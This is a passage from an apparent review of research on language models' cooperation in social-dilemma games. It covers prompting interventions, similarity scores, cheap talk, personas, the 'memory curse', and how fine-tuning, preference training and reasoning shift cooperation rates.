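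Changing the letters, the order of the options, the currency or the story made little difference. When the prompt revealed that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, evidently using the information to earn more. But when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection. The hint must have changed how it responds to defection, because it already cooperated fully with partners who never defected. The same hint could also help a partner who defects on purpose.

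Akata and colleagues also used the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, these payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. People often solve this problem by taking turns.

GPT-4 did not take turns with a program that alternated between the options. It chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points, compared with the 85 it would have earned from perfect turn-taking. Yet it could recognise the pattern when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move. Its predictions were right from round 5, or from round 3 if it was only observing the game.

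The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a technique they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then took turns from round 5 and matched the program in 80 per cent of rounds, which works out at 71 points. The technique also raised its matching rate from 60 to 90 per cent against a program that always chose ballet, and from 50 to 80 per cent against Claude 2.

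In a further experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, some with the prediction step and some without. In the battle of the sexes, the step raised people's average score by an estimated 0.74 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made mutual cooperation slightly more common but had no clear effect on scores. This difference makes sense because a player who correctly predicts the partner's move in the battle of the sexes knows which option to choose, while in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Many current models reason at length before answering, so they may already make such predictions without being asked.

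### Partners who think alike

A model may cooperate more when the prompt says that its partner is a copy of itself. This could be because it has a kind of loyalty to itself or because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so they were responding to the expected correlation rather than the partner's identity.

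Suppose that your partner makes the same choice as you with probability q, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. If you cooperate, you get 3 when your partner matches you and 0 otherwise, so you expect 3q. If you defect, you get 1 when your partner matches you and 5 otherwise:

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating earns more than defecting when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7, which is about 71 per cent. With a partner who matches you 90 per cent of the time, cooperating yields 2.7 points on average and defecting 1.4. With one who matches you half the time, cooperating yields 1.5 and defecting 3.

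This reasoning is controversial. The players choose at the same moment, so your choice doesn't cause your partner's. Causal decision theory therefore takes the partner's move as given and recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory uses the calculation above, because your choice is evidence of what a similar player will do.

Za and colleagues also found that models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction about "rationality", possibly because the word could refer to any of these theories. A user can't assume that asking a model to be rational will make it more competitive. Pal and colleagues' instruction to maximise points also affected some models far more than others.

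If instructions affect models so differently, developers need a way to forecast how a particular model will behave. Za and colleagues built a method that does this using only five to ten test scenarios per model. On other scenarios, it accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in behaviour on average and 70 per cent at best, which is enough for only a rough forecast.

### Similarity scores

An AI agent rarely knows whether its partner will reach the same conclusion. It may know only that the two gave the same answers to, say, 80 per cent of some set of questions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to similarity scores like this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, using scores from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions at each level.

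Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, which agrees with the results of *CoopEval*. The scores then had these effects:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply to 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises over several levels to 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises to 100% |
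| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, with a slow rise |

Six models reached full cooperation, at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest rather than generosity. Maximising its own payoff was an important consideration for every model, while the total welfare of both players rarely came up. The argument that similar reasoners would make the same choice became more common as the score rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100 per cent.

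The models' calculations also depend on what they assume a partner who doesn't match them will do. The threshold of 5/7 assumes that such a partner makes the opposite choice, but most models in the study assumed that the partner would defect. With the usual payoffs, cooperating still yields 3q in that case, but defecting yields only 1, so the threshold falls to one third.

Kundu and colleagues propose a theory that avoids this problem by asking whether two players who already use the same strategy have a reason to leave it. When one player switches, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays put. With the usual payoffs, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects b + 5(1 − b) = 5 − 4b points, which is less than the 3 points from staying whenever b is above one half. They find the same threshold for their own prisoner's dilemma and public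 goods game. In practice, though, models had much more difficulty cooperating on the basis of similarity when the game had more than two players.

#### Meaningless scores

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it reflects how the partner plays. To test whether models take this into account, the researchers told them what the score was based on. Some sources were plausibly relevant, such as questions about decision theory or moral choices, while two were random sequences of die rolls and coin tosses. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the random sequences carried no information. But when the score from these sequences was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

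Naming a source also changed Claude's unusual pattern. Its cooperation, which had fallen to zero at the highest scores, now rose with the score and stayed generally high from 60 per cent upwards. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten decisions per level, but the fall to zero is hardly a stable part of Claude's fingerprint, since it disappeared when the prompt named a source.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had the pairs play each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that nearly all the models defected. When each model instead judged for itself how similar its partner's answers and reasoning were, it gave higher scores, and the average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62, compared with 2 for full cooperation. On questions about personality and moral choices,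 models given simple agreement rates achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, a better result than all but one of the methods for encouraging cooperation in *CoopEval*.

These averages do not show the risk to individual players. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini both receive a similarity score of 90 per cent, Gemini will cooperate and GPT-5.4 mini will exploit it. The two models may well give the same answers to most other questions, but the outcome here depends on how they respond to the score, and they respond to it differently.

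These games lasted one round, so the study could measure a change in the opening move but not how the information affects forgiveness or retaliation. It's unclear how long a model would keep cooperating with a supposedly similar partner who had just exploited it.

### Messages before each move

Players in a repeated game can also influence each other by talking. Economists call messages cheap talk when they have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and don't have to be true. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of players using the same model exchanged one-sentence messages before each move. Each player wrote its message before seeing the other's.

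The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in ten-round games. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that have the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 but create weaker conflicts or none. They described each game in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project. For every combination of model, game and description, they ran 100 matches with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200.

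Their main measure was how often a player's move differed from its own previous move. On average, messages reduced this switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations. Switching rose significantly in five, all of which described the game as a social or team situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the switching rates were as follows, in per cent:

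| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2 | 13.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0 | 21.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3 | 35.5 |

#### Steadier play and more cooperative play

The switching rate measures how steady a player is but not how cooperative, since neither a player who defects in all ten rounds nor one who cooperates in all ten ever switches. Switching can also be sensible, as in tit-for-tat, which switches after its partner does.

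The average cooperation rate can hide these differences. If half the players in a group always cooperate and half always defect, the group's cooperation rate is 50 per cent in every round. The rate is also about 50 per cent if every player decides by tossing a coin, but then no individual's choices are predictable.

In this experiment, messages made play steadier and more cooperative. In each game, players chose option A, the cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma, 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per player per round.

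But some of the instability that the messages removed came from a strange pattern in Qwen's play. Without messages, Qwen switched options 94.4 per cent of the time across the four games. A player who chooses independently each round, cooperating with probability p, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above one half, so Qwen must have been alternating systematically. It alternated even in Harmony, a game where option A gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does and both players do best by choosing it. Both copies of Qwen alternated from start to finish in 591 of 600 Harmony matches, usually in step with each other.

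Two players who alternate in step choose B after both have chosen A, and A after both have chosen B. Messages that end this pattern change how each move depends on the previous round, in particular the response to mutual cooperation. However, it's hard to see the original pattern as a strategy because, as Lorè and colleagues note, a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce the same moves. Qwen and Granite, the two models that alternated most, also account for most of the average improvement. Messages might help larger models much less, since they already tend to continue mutual cooperation.

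#### Does the content matter?

To test whether the models were responding to the content of the messages, the researchers replayed recorded matches with different text in place of the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected switching rate by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. Unrelated text presented as the partner's message increased switching by 8.2 points. Qwen therefore responded partly to the content and partly to the extra text in the prompt. For Falcon, unrelated text had about the same effect as a real message.

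The effect of a message's content also depended on what the partner had just done. The researchers compared a standard message about mutual benefit with one in which the partner put itself first. After the partner chose A, Gemma's expected switching rate was 11.9 points higher with the selfish message than with the mutual-benefit message. After the partner chose B, it was 24.3 points lower with the selfish message. An average over all rounds would largely hide these opposite effects.

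In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) also found that messages generally made the same four models steadier, though they tested only the prisoner's dilemma and used a different measure. They fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rate over the ten rounds and measured how far the rates strayed from it. In the neutral version of the game, this error fell with messages from 0.374 to 0.058 for Qwen and from 0.052 to 0.032 for Falcon, though Falcon's change could be due to chance. The measure misses some unstable play, because two players who alternate between cooperating and defecting out of step cancel each other out in the average.

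### Playing a character

Giving a model a character is a less direct way to influence its play. Ye, Cao and colleagues varied only the format of a character description. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) compared 20 characters in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* and found that the choice of model often mattered more than the character.

The game has the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs but calls the options "split" and "steal". The characters included a psychology student who forgives easily, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, and a man who retaliates when betrayed. Four small open models each played every character at two temperature settings, in 160 matches of 15 rounds. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which received no character or strategy. Before each move, the players talked to each other in Portuguese.

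Both players chose to split in about 74 per cent of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most of their matches, although some of their characters were selfish, vengeful or desperate for money. The two Gemma models varied more.

The characters still had some influence. The researchers grouped them by personality, using Claude Opus 4.6 to rate their traits. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while the "analytical" group stole most often from a partner who split. But that group had only two characters, a detached rationalist and a student who loves risk. Each character also played only one match per model and temperature setting, so differences between individual characters could easily be due to chance.

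These matches provide little evidence about whether a character changes the conditional rule. The partner usually cooperated, and the classification labels any player who always splits "Always Split", even one that would have retaliated after a theft. The published definition of grim trigger is also too broad. A player gets that label if it opens with a split and, after some theft by the partner, steals in every later round. If the partner steals in the last round, no rounds remain, so any player that opened with a split and stole at least once gets the label.

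The conversations also make the results harder to interpret, because Ministral often announced its decision while talking and its partner could respond before choosing. A character may have affected the results through what the model said as well as what it chose. Programs that follow fixed strategies, including some that steal regularly, would be better partners for testing this. Leon and colleagues also recommend partners with fixed policies for future experiments.

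A model given a description of someone's background also has to infer how that person would play. A direct instruction, such as Pal and colleagues' command to exploit the other player, leaves less room for interpretation.

### After the instruction is gone

These interventions don't change a model's weights, so even a simple instruction like "play tit-for-tat" has to be in the prompt of every match. Such an instruction can serve as a baseline for training methods.

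Within a match, however, the effect of a message can outlast the message. Messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points over the four games, but when Lorè and colleagues deleted the latest message from its recorded matches, the expected switching rate changed by less than one point. The earlier messages and the steadier record of play still in the prompt may have kept Granite's choices steady. If so, the effect would also depend on how much of the history the model can see.

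Training, by contrast, can change how a model reasons about correlated partners in every later conversation. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, one of the models that cooperated fully at high similarity scores, on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. In these games, a player who cooperates gives up one point so that the copy gains two.

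For each prompt, Kimi wrote 16 replies, and each reply's score was the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15. If a share c of the replies cooperate, a cooperating reply earns about 2c − 1 points and a defecting one about 2c. Defection always scores about one point more, so training reinforces it, even though each reply would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

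In 20 answers before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational. After 70 training steps, it said so 18 times. It also became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked an abstract question, so training affected more than its play in the games. Developers are unlikely to train models on games exactly like these, but other training against similar partners could have a similar but weaker effect. The model would then be less likely to cooperate in response to a high similarity score.

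## How cooperation differs between pretrained, fine-tuned and reasoning models

Some developers release copies of an open model from each stage of training, so researchers can check when its cooperation changes. In repeated games, models cooperate less on average after supervised fine-tuning than their base models do, and their cooperation drops more when they can see a longer history. This is the opposite of what one would expect if training on human preferences made models cooperative. But some base models probably cooperate at high rates only because they ignore the payoffs. Reasoning before answering also reduced cooperation, sometimes drastically, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025.

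### The memory curse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that giving players more history than the last few rounds often reduces cooperation. In theory, memory should help players cooperate, because they can only reward or punish what they remember.

Copies of seven open models played each other for up to 500 rounds in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money. If the claims differ, both receive the lower sum, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. Claiming the maximum counts as cooperation. The prompt gave a high probability of another round, such as 99 per cent, and instructed the models to maximise their long-term reward. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move.

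The researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from 0 to 80. Here are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Game and model | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS 120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Public goods, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
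| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Trust game, Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed. They classify the other ten as immune because, they say, cooperation always stayed at 95 per cent or above. Results vary widely among the cursed combinations. With 80 rounds of history instead of 2, Qwen's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma was 81 points lower, but Mistral's in the trust game was only 3 points lower.

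#### Why more history can hurt

The proposed mechanism is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both moves then influence play for as long as they remain in the prompt. If the prompt shows only the last two rounds, they soon drop out, which has much the same effect as forgiveness. If it shows 80, they stay for 80 rounds, and each new defection adds to the record.

The best evidence for this comes from a trust game test in which the researchers kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the prompt alone can't explain the decline. In another test, a player who saw 80 rounds played against one who saw two. The one who saw more rounds cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

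Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. As the history grew, words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common, while words about trust and cooperation became rarer, falling by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B. They conclude that models lose sight of the long-term benefits of cooperation. This evidence is weaker, because a model has less cooperation to write about when a match has gone badly, whatever the cause.

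Written reasoning generally made the curse worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the trust game when it answered directly and 6.9 per cent when it reasoned first. Reasoning first lowered cooperation by 77 percentage points for Qwen and 65 for Gemma. These are the most extreme cases, since the researchers picked the game that challenged each model most.

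#### Fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning

To test whether a different style of reasoning would help, the researchers fine-tuned a low-rank adapter for Mistral 7B. The training examples were pieces of reasoning from the public goods game that dwelt on long-term consequences. These are the cooperation rates with 80 rounds of history, in per cent:

| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (the training game) | 50.3 | 99.9 |
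| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |

The change carried over to three games outside the training, and these games label their options differently, so the model had not just learned to repeat a label. The change was less reliable in the traveler's dilemma, where 12 to 25 per cent of runs still fell to low claims at some history lengths. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding stayed about the same or rose slightly.

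It's less clear that the model learned to think ahead. The researchers selected the examples by their reasoning and ignored the moves, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned a general habit of cooperating. Its partners in these matches were copies of itself, and a model that cooperates unconditionally would also score 100 per cent against its copies. Matches against an unconditional defector would distinguish between the two explanations.

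### Three stages of training

*Coopshift*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, looks for the stage of training at which the curse appears. It covers seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and compares three versions of each: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and an "aligned" model trained further on preferences or rewards. For four families, that further training was direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to favour the preferred answer in each pair. For the other three, it was some form of reinforcement learning.

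Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round. With forty rounds of history, the average cooperation rates in the five games where all players have the same two options were as follows, in per cent:

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
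| Common resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation | Pay so that the others receive a benefit | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets if one player pays | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | Join a project that pays only if enough others join | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Cooperation was also lower after post-training in the sixth game, a trust game with one investor and two trustees. In the traveler's dilemma, it was higher. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, base models claimed about 40 on average, SFT models 67 and aligned models 62.

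Increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in SFT models and 10.9 in aligned models, averaged over all the games except the traveler's dilemma. SFT accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference between base and aligned models. Every SFT and aligned model cooperated less with the longer history, and in six of the seven families their cooperation fell more than the base model's. In the seventh, InternLM2, cooperation fell by 7.6 points in the base model and by less than 3 in the SFT and aligned models.

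With only seven families, the averages are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the extra decline after SFT runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points. The further decline from SFT to the aligned stage could be zero.

### Why some base models seem so cooperative

In the donation game, a player pays a cost to give a benefit to each of two others. Base models donated 54.3 per cent of the time whether the others' combined benefit was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost. A player who cared about the others should donate more often when a donation does more good, so the identical rates look more like indifference to the payoffs than generosity.

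The average also hides enormous differences between families. These are the donation rates with forty rounds of history, in per cent:

| Family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 8B | 89 | 14 | 6 |
| Mistral / Zephyr 7B | 48 | 27 | 15 |
| InternLM2 7B | 42 | 31 | 35 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 1 | 4 | 3 |

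SmolLM2's base model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in all five games in the earlier table, but in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperating means claiming a lot, it claimed only about 4 out of 100. These results are inconsistent with a general preference for cooperation, and a habit of choosing a particular position or label could produce both. The InternLM2 base model cooperated between 35 and 46 per cent of the time in all five games at every payoff level, not far from random choice.

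The base models of OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade clearly respond to the payoffs. Both nearly always joined the assurance project, where cooperation pays if the others cooperate, and almost never donated. In the volunteer's dilemma, OLMo's rate of volunteering fell from 83 to 30 per cent as the cost rose. These two families are therefore a fairer test of what later training does. Over the five games, OLMo's average cooperation fell from about 42 per cent to 26 after SFT and stayed there. Nemotron's stayed near 45 per cent after SFT, then fell to 39 after further training on human preferences. Cooperation declined in both families, but much less than in those whose base models almost always cooperated.

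The same problem affects the memory result, because a model that always chooses the same option can't react to a longer history. SmolLM2's base model showed no change between two rounds of history and forty. But the later versions of OLMo and Nemotron were also more sensitive to history than their base models. With the longer history, OLMo's cooperation rose by 1.7 points before SFT but fell by 13.5 points after it. Nemotron's fell by 6.0 points in the base model, 10.9 after SFT and 19.7 at the aligned stage. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen the memory curse even in models whose base versions already responded to the game.

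#### Self-play magnifies small differences

When copies of a model play each other, comparing two training stages changes both players at once. Suppose an invented model cooperates with probability 0.95 after its partner cooperates and 0.20 after its partner defects. Its long-run cooperation rate c against a copy satisfies

c = 0.95c + 0.20(1 − c),

so c is 0.80. If training lowers the first probability to 0.90, c falls to 0.67. Against a partner who always cooperates 80 per cent of the time, the same change would lower the rate only from 0.80 to 0.76. A difference of 13 points in self-play can thus come from a change in the model's own rule that is worth 4 points against a fixed partner.

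*Coopshift* partly addresses this by giving SFT and aligned models the same records of past public goods games. When the prompt described a 99 per cent chance of another round, showing the records rather than hiding them lowered contributions by 16 points in SFT models and 22 in aligned models. When the prompt described the round as final, contributions fell more in SFT models (16 points) than in aligned models (12 points), but results varied so much between families that this reversal could be due to chance. The test did not include base models, so it can't show how much of the difference between base and SFT models in self-play comes from the model's own rule.

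#### One decision or many

Whether the aligned models cooperate more than the SFT models depends on whether the game is repeated. In this table, a positive number means that the aligned models cooperated more, in percentage points:

| Game | Single decision | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
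| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |

The result is clearest in the volunteer's dilemma, where all seven families shifted in the same direction. In the other games, the families differed too much for the average to be reliable. Even so, a developer who tested only single decisions could conclude that the last stage of training had made a model more cooperative when it had become less cooperative in repeated games.

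#### A later stage that raised cooperation

For Nemotron-Cascade, *Coopshift* follows four further stages of reinforcement learning. The cooperation rates below cover six games, including the trust game, in per cent:

| Stage | Single decision | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 |
| SFT | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| Human preferences (the aligned version) | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 |
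| Following instructions | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| Programming | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 |
| Software repair | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 |

The instruction-following stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit requirements about its answers. With forty rounds visible, cooperation rose by 17 points, although that description of the training doesn't mention games or cooperation. The model also became temporarily less responsive to incentives. Across the range of payoffs tested in the five symmetric games, cooperation dropped by about 13 points before this stage but by less than 1 point after it. By the final stage, the response to payoffs had returned and cooperation was still close to the base model's level.

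The fall with longer history remained larger than the base model's 6.4 points at every later stage, ranging from 7.5 to 11.7 points. After the programming stage, though, the difference was only about 1 point and could easily be chance.

### Does alignment training make models cooperative?

A common explanation for why language models cooperate is that people reward agreeable answers during training. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback favours cooperative behaviour, even if the pretraining text contains every kind of response to a social dilemma.

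*Coopshift* provides some support for this. Preference training raised Zephyr's contributions to the public good from 54 to 89 per cent, and in several games aligned models cooperated more than SFT models in single decisions. But Zephyr is an exception, as the two stages of post-training together usually lowered cooperation in repeated games. Most of that drop came with SFT, before preference training. The effect also depends heavily on the model family. In the public goods game, differences between families account for 91 per cent of the variation in the gap between base and SFT models, and differences between payoff settings account for the rest. The families used different training examples and rewards, so SFT does not have a single effect across them.

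Research on models' internals also poses a problem for this explanation. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that one such study found a cooperative tendency in the base version of Llama 3 8B, and that the tendency was weaker after instruction tuning.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions, using the probabilities each model assigned to the possible moves. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons on repeated games, while the aligned model did better in 57 of 71 on one-shot games. Within most of the longer games, aligned models predicted the first round better and base models predicted the later rounds better.

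Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment favours the cooperative, fair behaviour that people approve of, and so fails to capture how people bluff and retaliate. Yet they found that aligned models' predictions in one-shot games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The aligned models may have learned textbook answers more than cooperative ones. A model that predicts retaliation well also may not retaliate when it plays, so these results can't show how post-training changes a model's own strategy. The broader conclusion of Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) is their title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

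### Reasoning and "calculated greed"

A 2012 study found that people who decided quickly contributed more to a public good than those who decided slowly, though researchers still debate this result. Li and Shirado tested whether language models likewise cooperate less when they reason.

GPT-4o played a single-round public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, in which each player either kept or contributed 100 points. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps.

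In a second version, GPT-4o answered and was then told to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. This made it 57.7 per cent less likely to contribute. But the instruction could suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the drop may not come from reflection alone.

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who would receive double. The dictator game column shows the average share of 100 points that the model gave away, and the other columns show how often it cooperated, all in per cent:

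| Model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses a single model with extended thinking on or off, and cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 points in the last two games. The models in the other pairs also differ in their training, which could explain some of the larger gaps.

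The ordinary models' generosity isn't a fixed trait either. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study but never in the neutral single-round game that Pal and colleagues used. Li and Shirado's prompt described cooperation as giving points to a partner and left it uncertain whether the two would interact again.

#### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. The prompt didn't include the number of rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures are consistent with the total a group gained compared with its members keeping every endowment, which can't exceed 4,000.

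In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started at 95 per cent cooperation and o1 at 20 per cent. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the group's cooperation settled below 50 per cent. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it gained from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. By cooperating less, as a reciprocating player would, GPT-4o limited how much o1 could exploit it.

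### Free-riding with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models would cooperate if they could reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pool. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6.

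In one of the groups, players could also spend tokens on sanctions after seeing the contributions. A token spent on a reward gave another player one token, and a token spent on a punishment took away three. These are the average contributions and the share of decisions that counted as free-riding, meaning contributions of 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding, % |
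|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens. All the reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but only some of them were free-riders. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens.

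The results for o3-mini also complicate the claim that reasoning itself causes the problem, because the model's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning across its three settings. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for the others, so the trend is uncertain. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something in that company's training could explain some of their difference from the other models.

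With high reasoning, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per player per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Punishment is a likely reason, since each token spent on it destroys four tokens in total. This model used almost as many punishments as rewards, while GPT-4o used almost no punishments and people used more punishments than rewards.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons players gave for their decisions. Players whose cooperation increased over time appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often than players whose cooperation declined, who more often mentioned equilibrium strategies or the advantages of free-riding. The prompt set no goal, so the models that tried to maximise their own payoff did so without being told to.

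### Newer reasoning models

The reasoning models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025. Kundu and colleagues found that newer models still tend to defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Results for repeated games are more varied. GPT-5 cooperated almost throughout Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games. None of these studies compared the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't show how much reasoning affected its play.

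The effect of training for reasoning also varies between models in *Coopshift*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming changed Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation by only a few points. In the DeepSeekMath family of mathematics models, reinforcement learning cut contributions to the public good from 36 to 4 per cent.

Downes and colleagues suggest that better reasoning makes a model follow whatever incentives the prompt states, so it should cooperate more when they favor cooperation and defect more when they don't. As an example of incentives that reward cooperation, they cite a 2026 study in which reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than chat models when helping others could improve a player's reputation.

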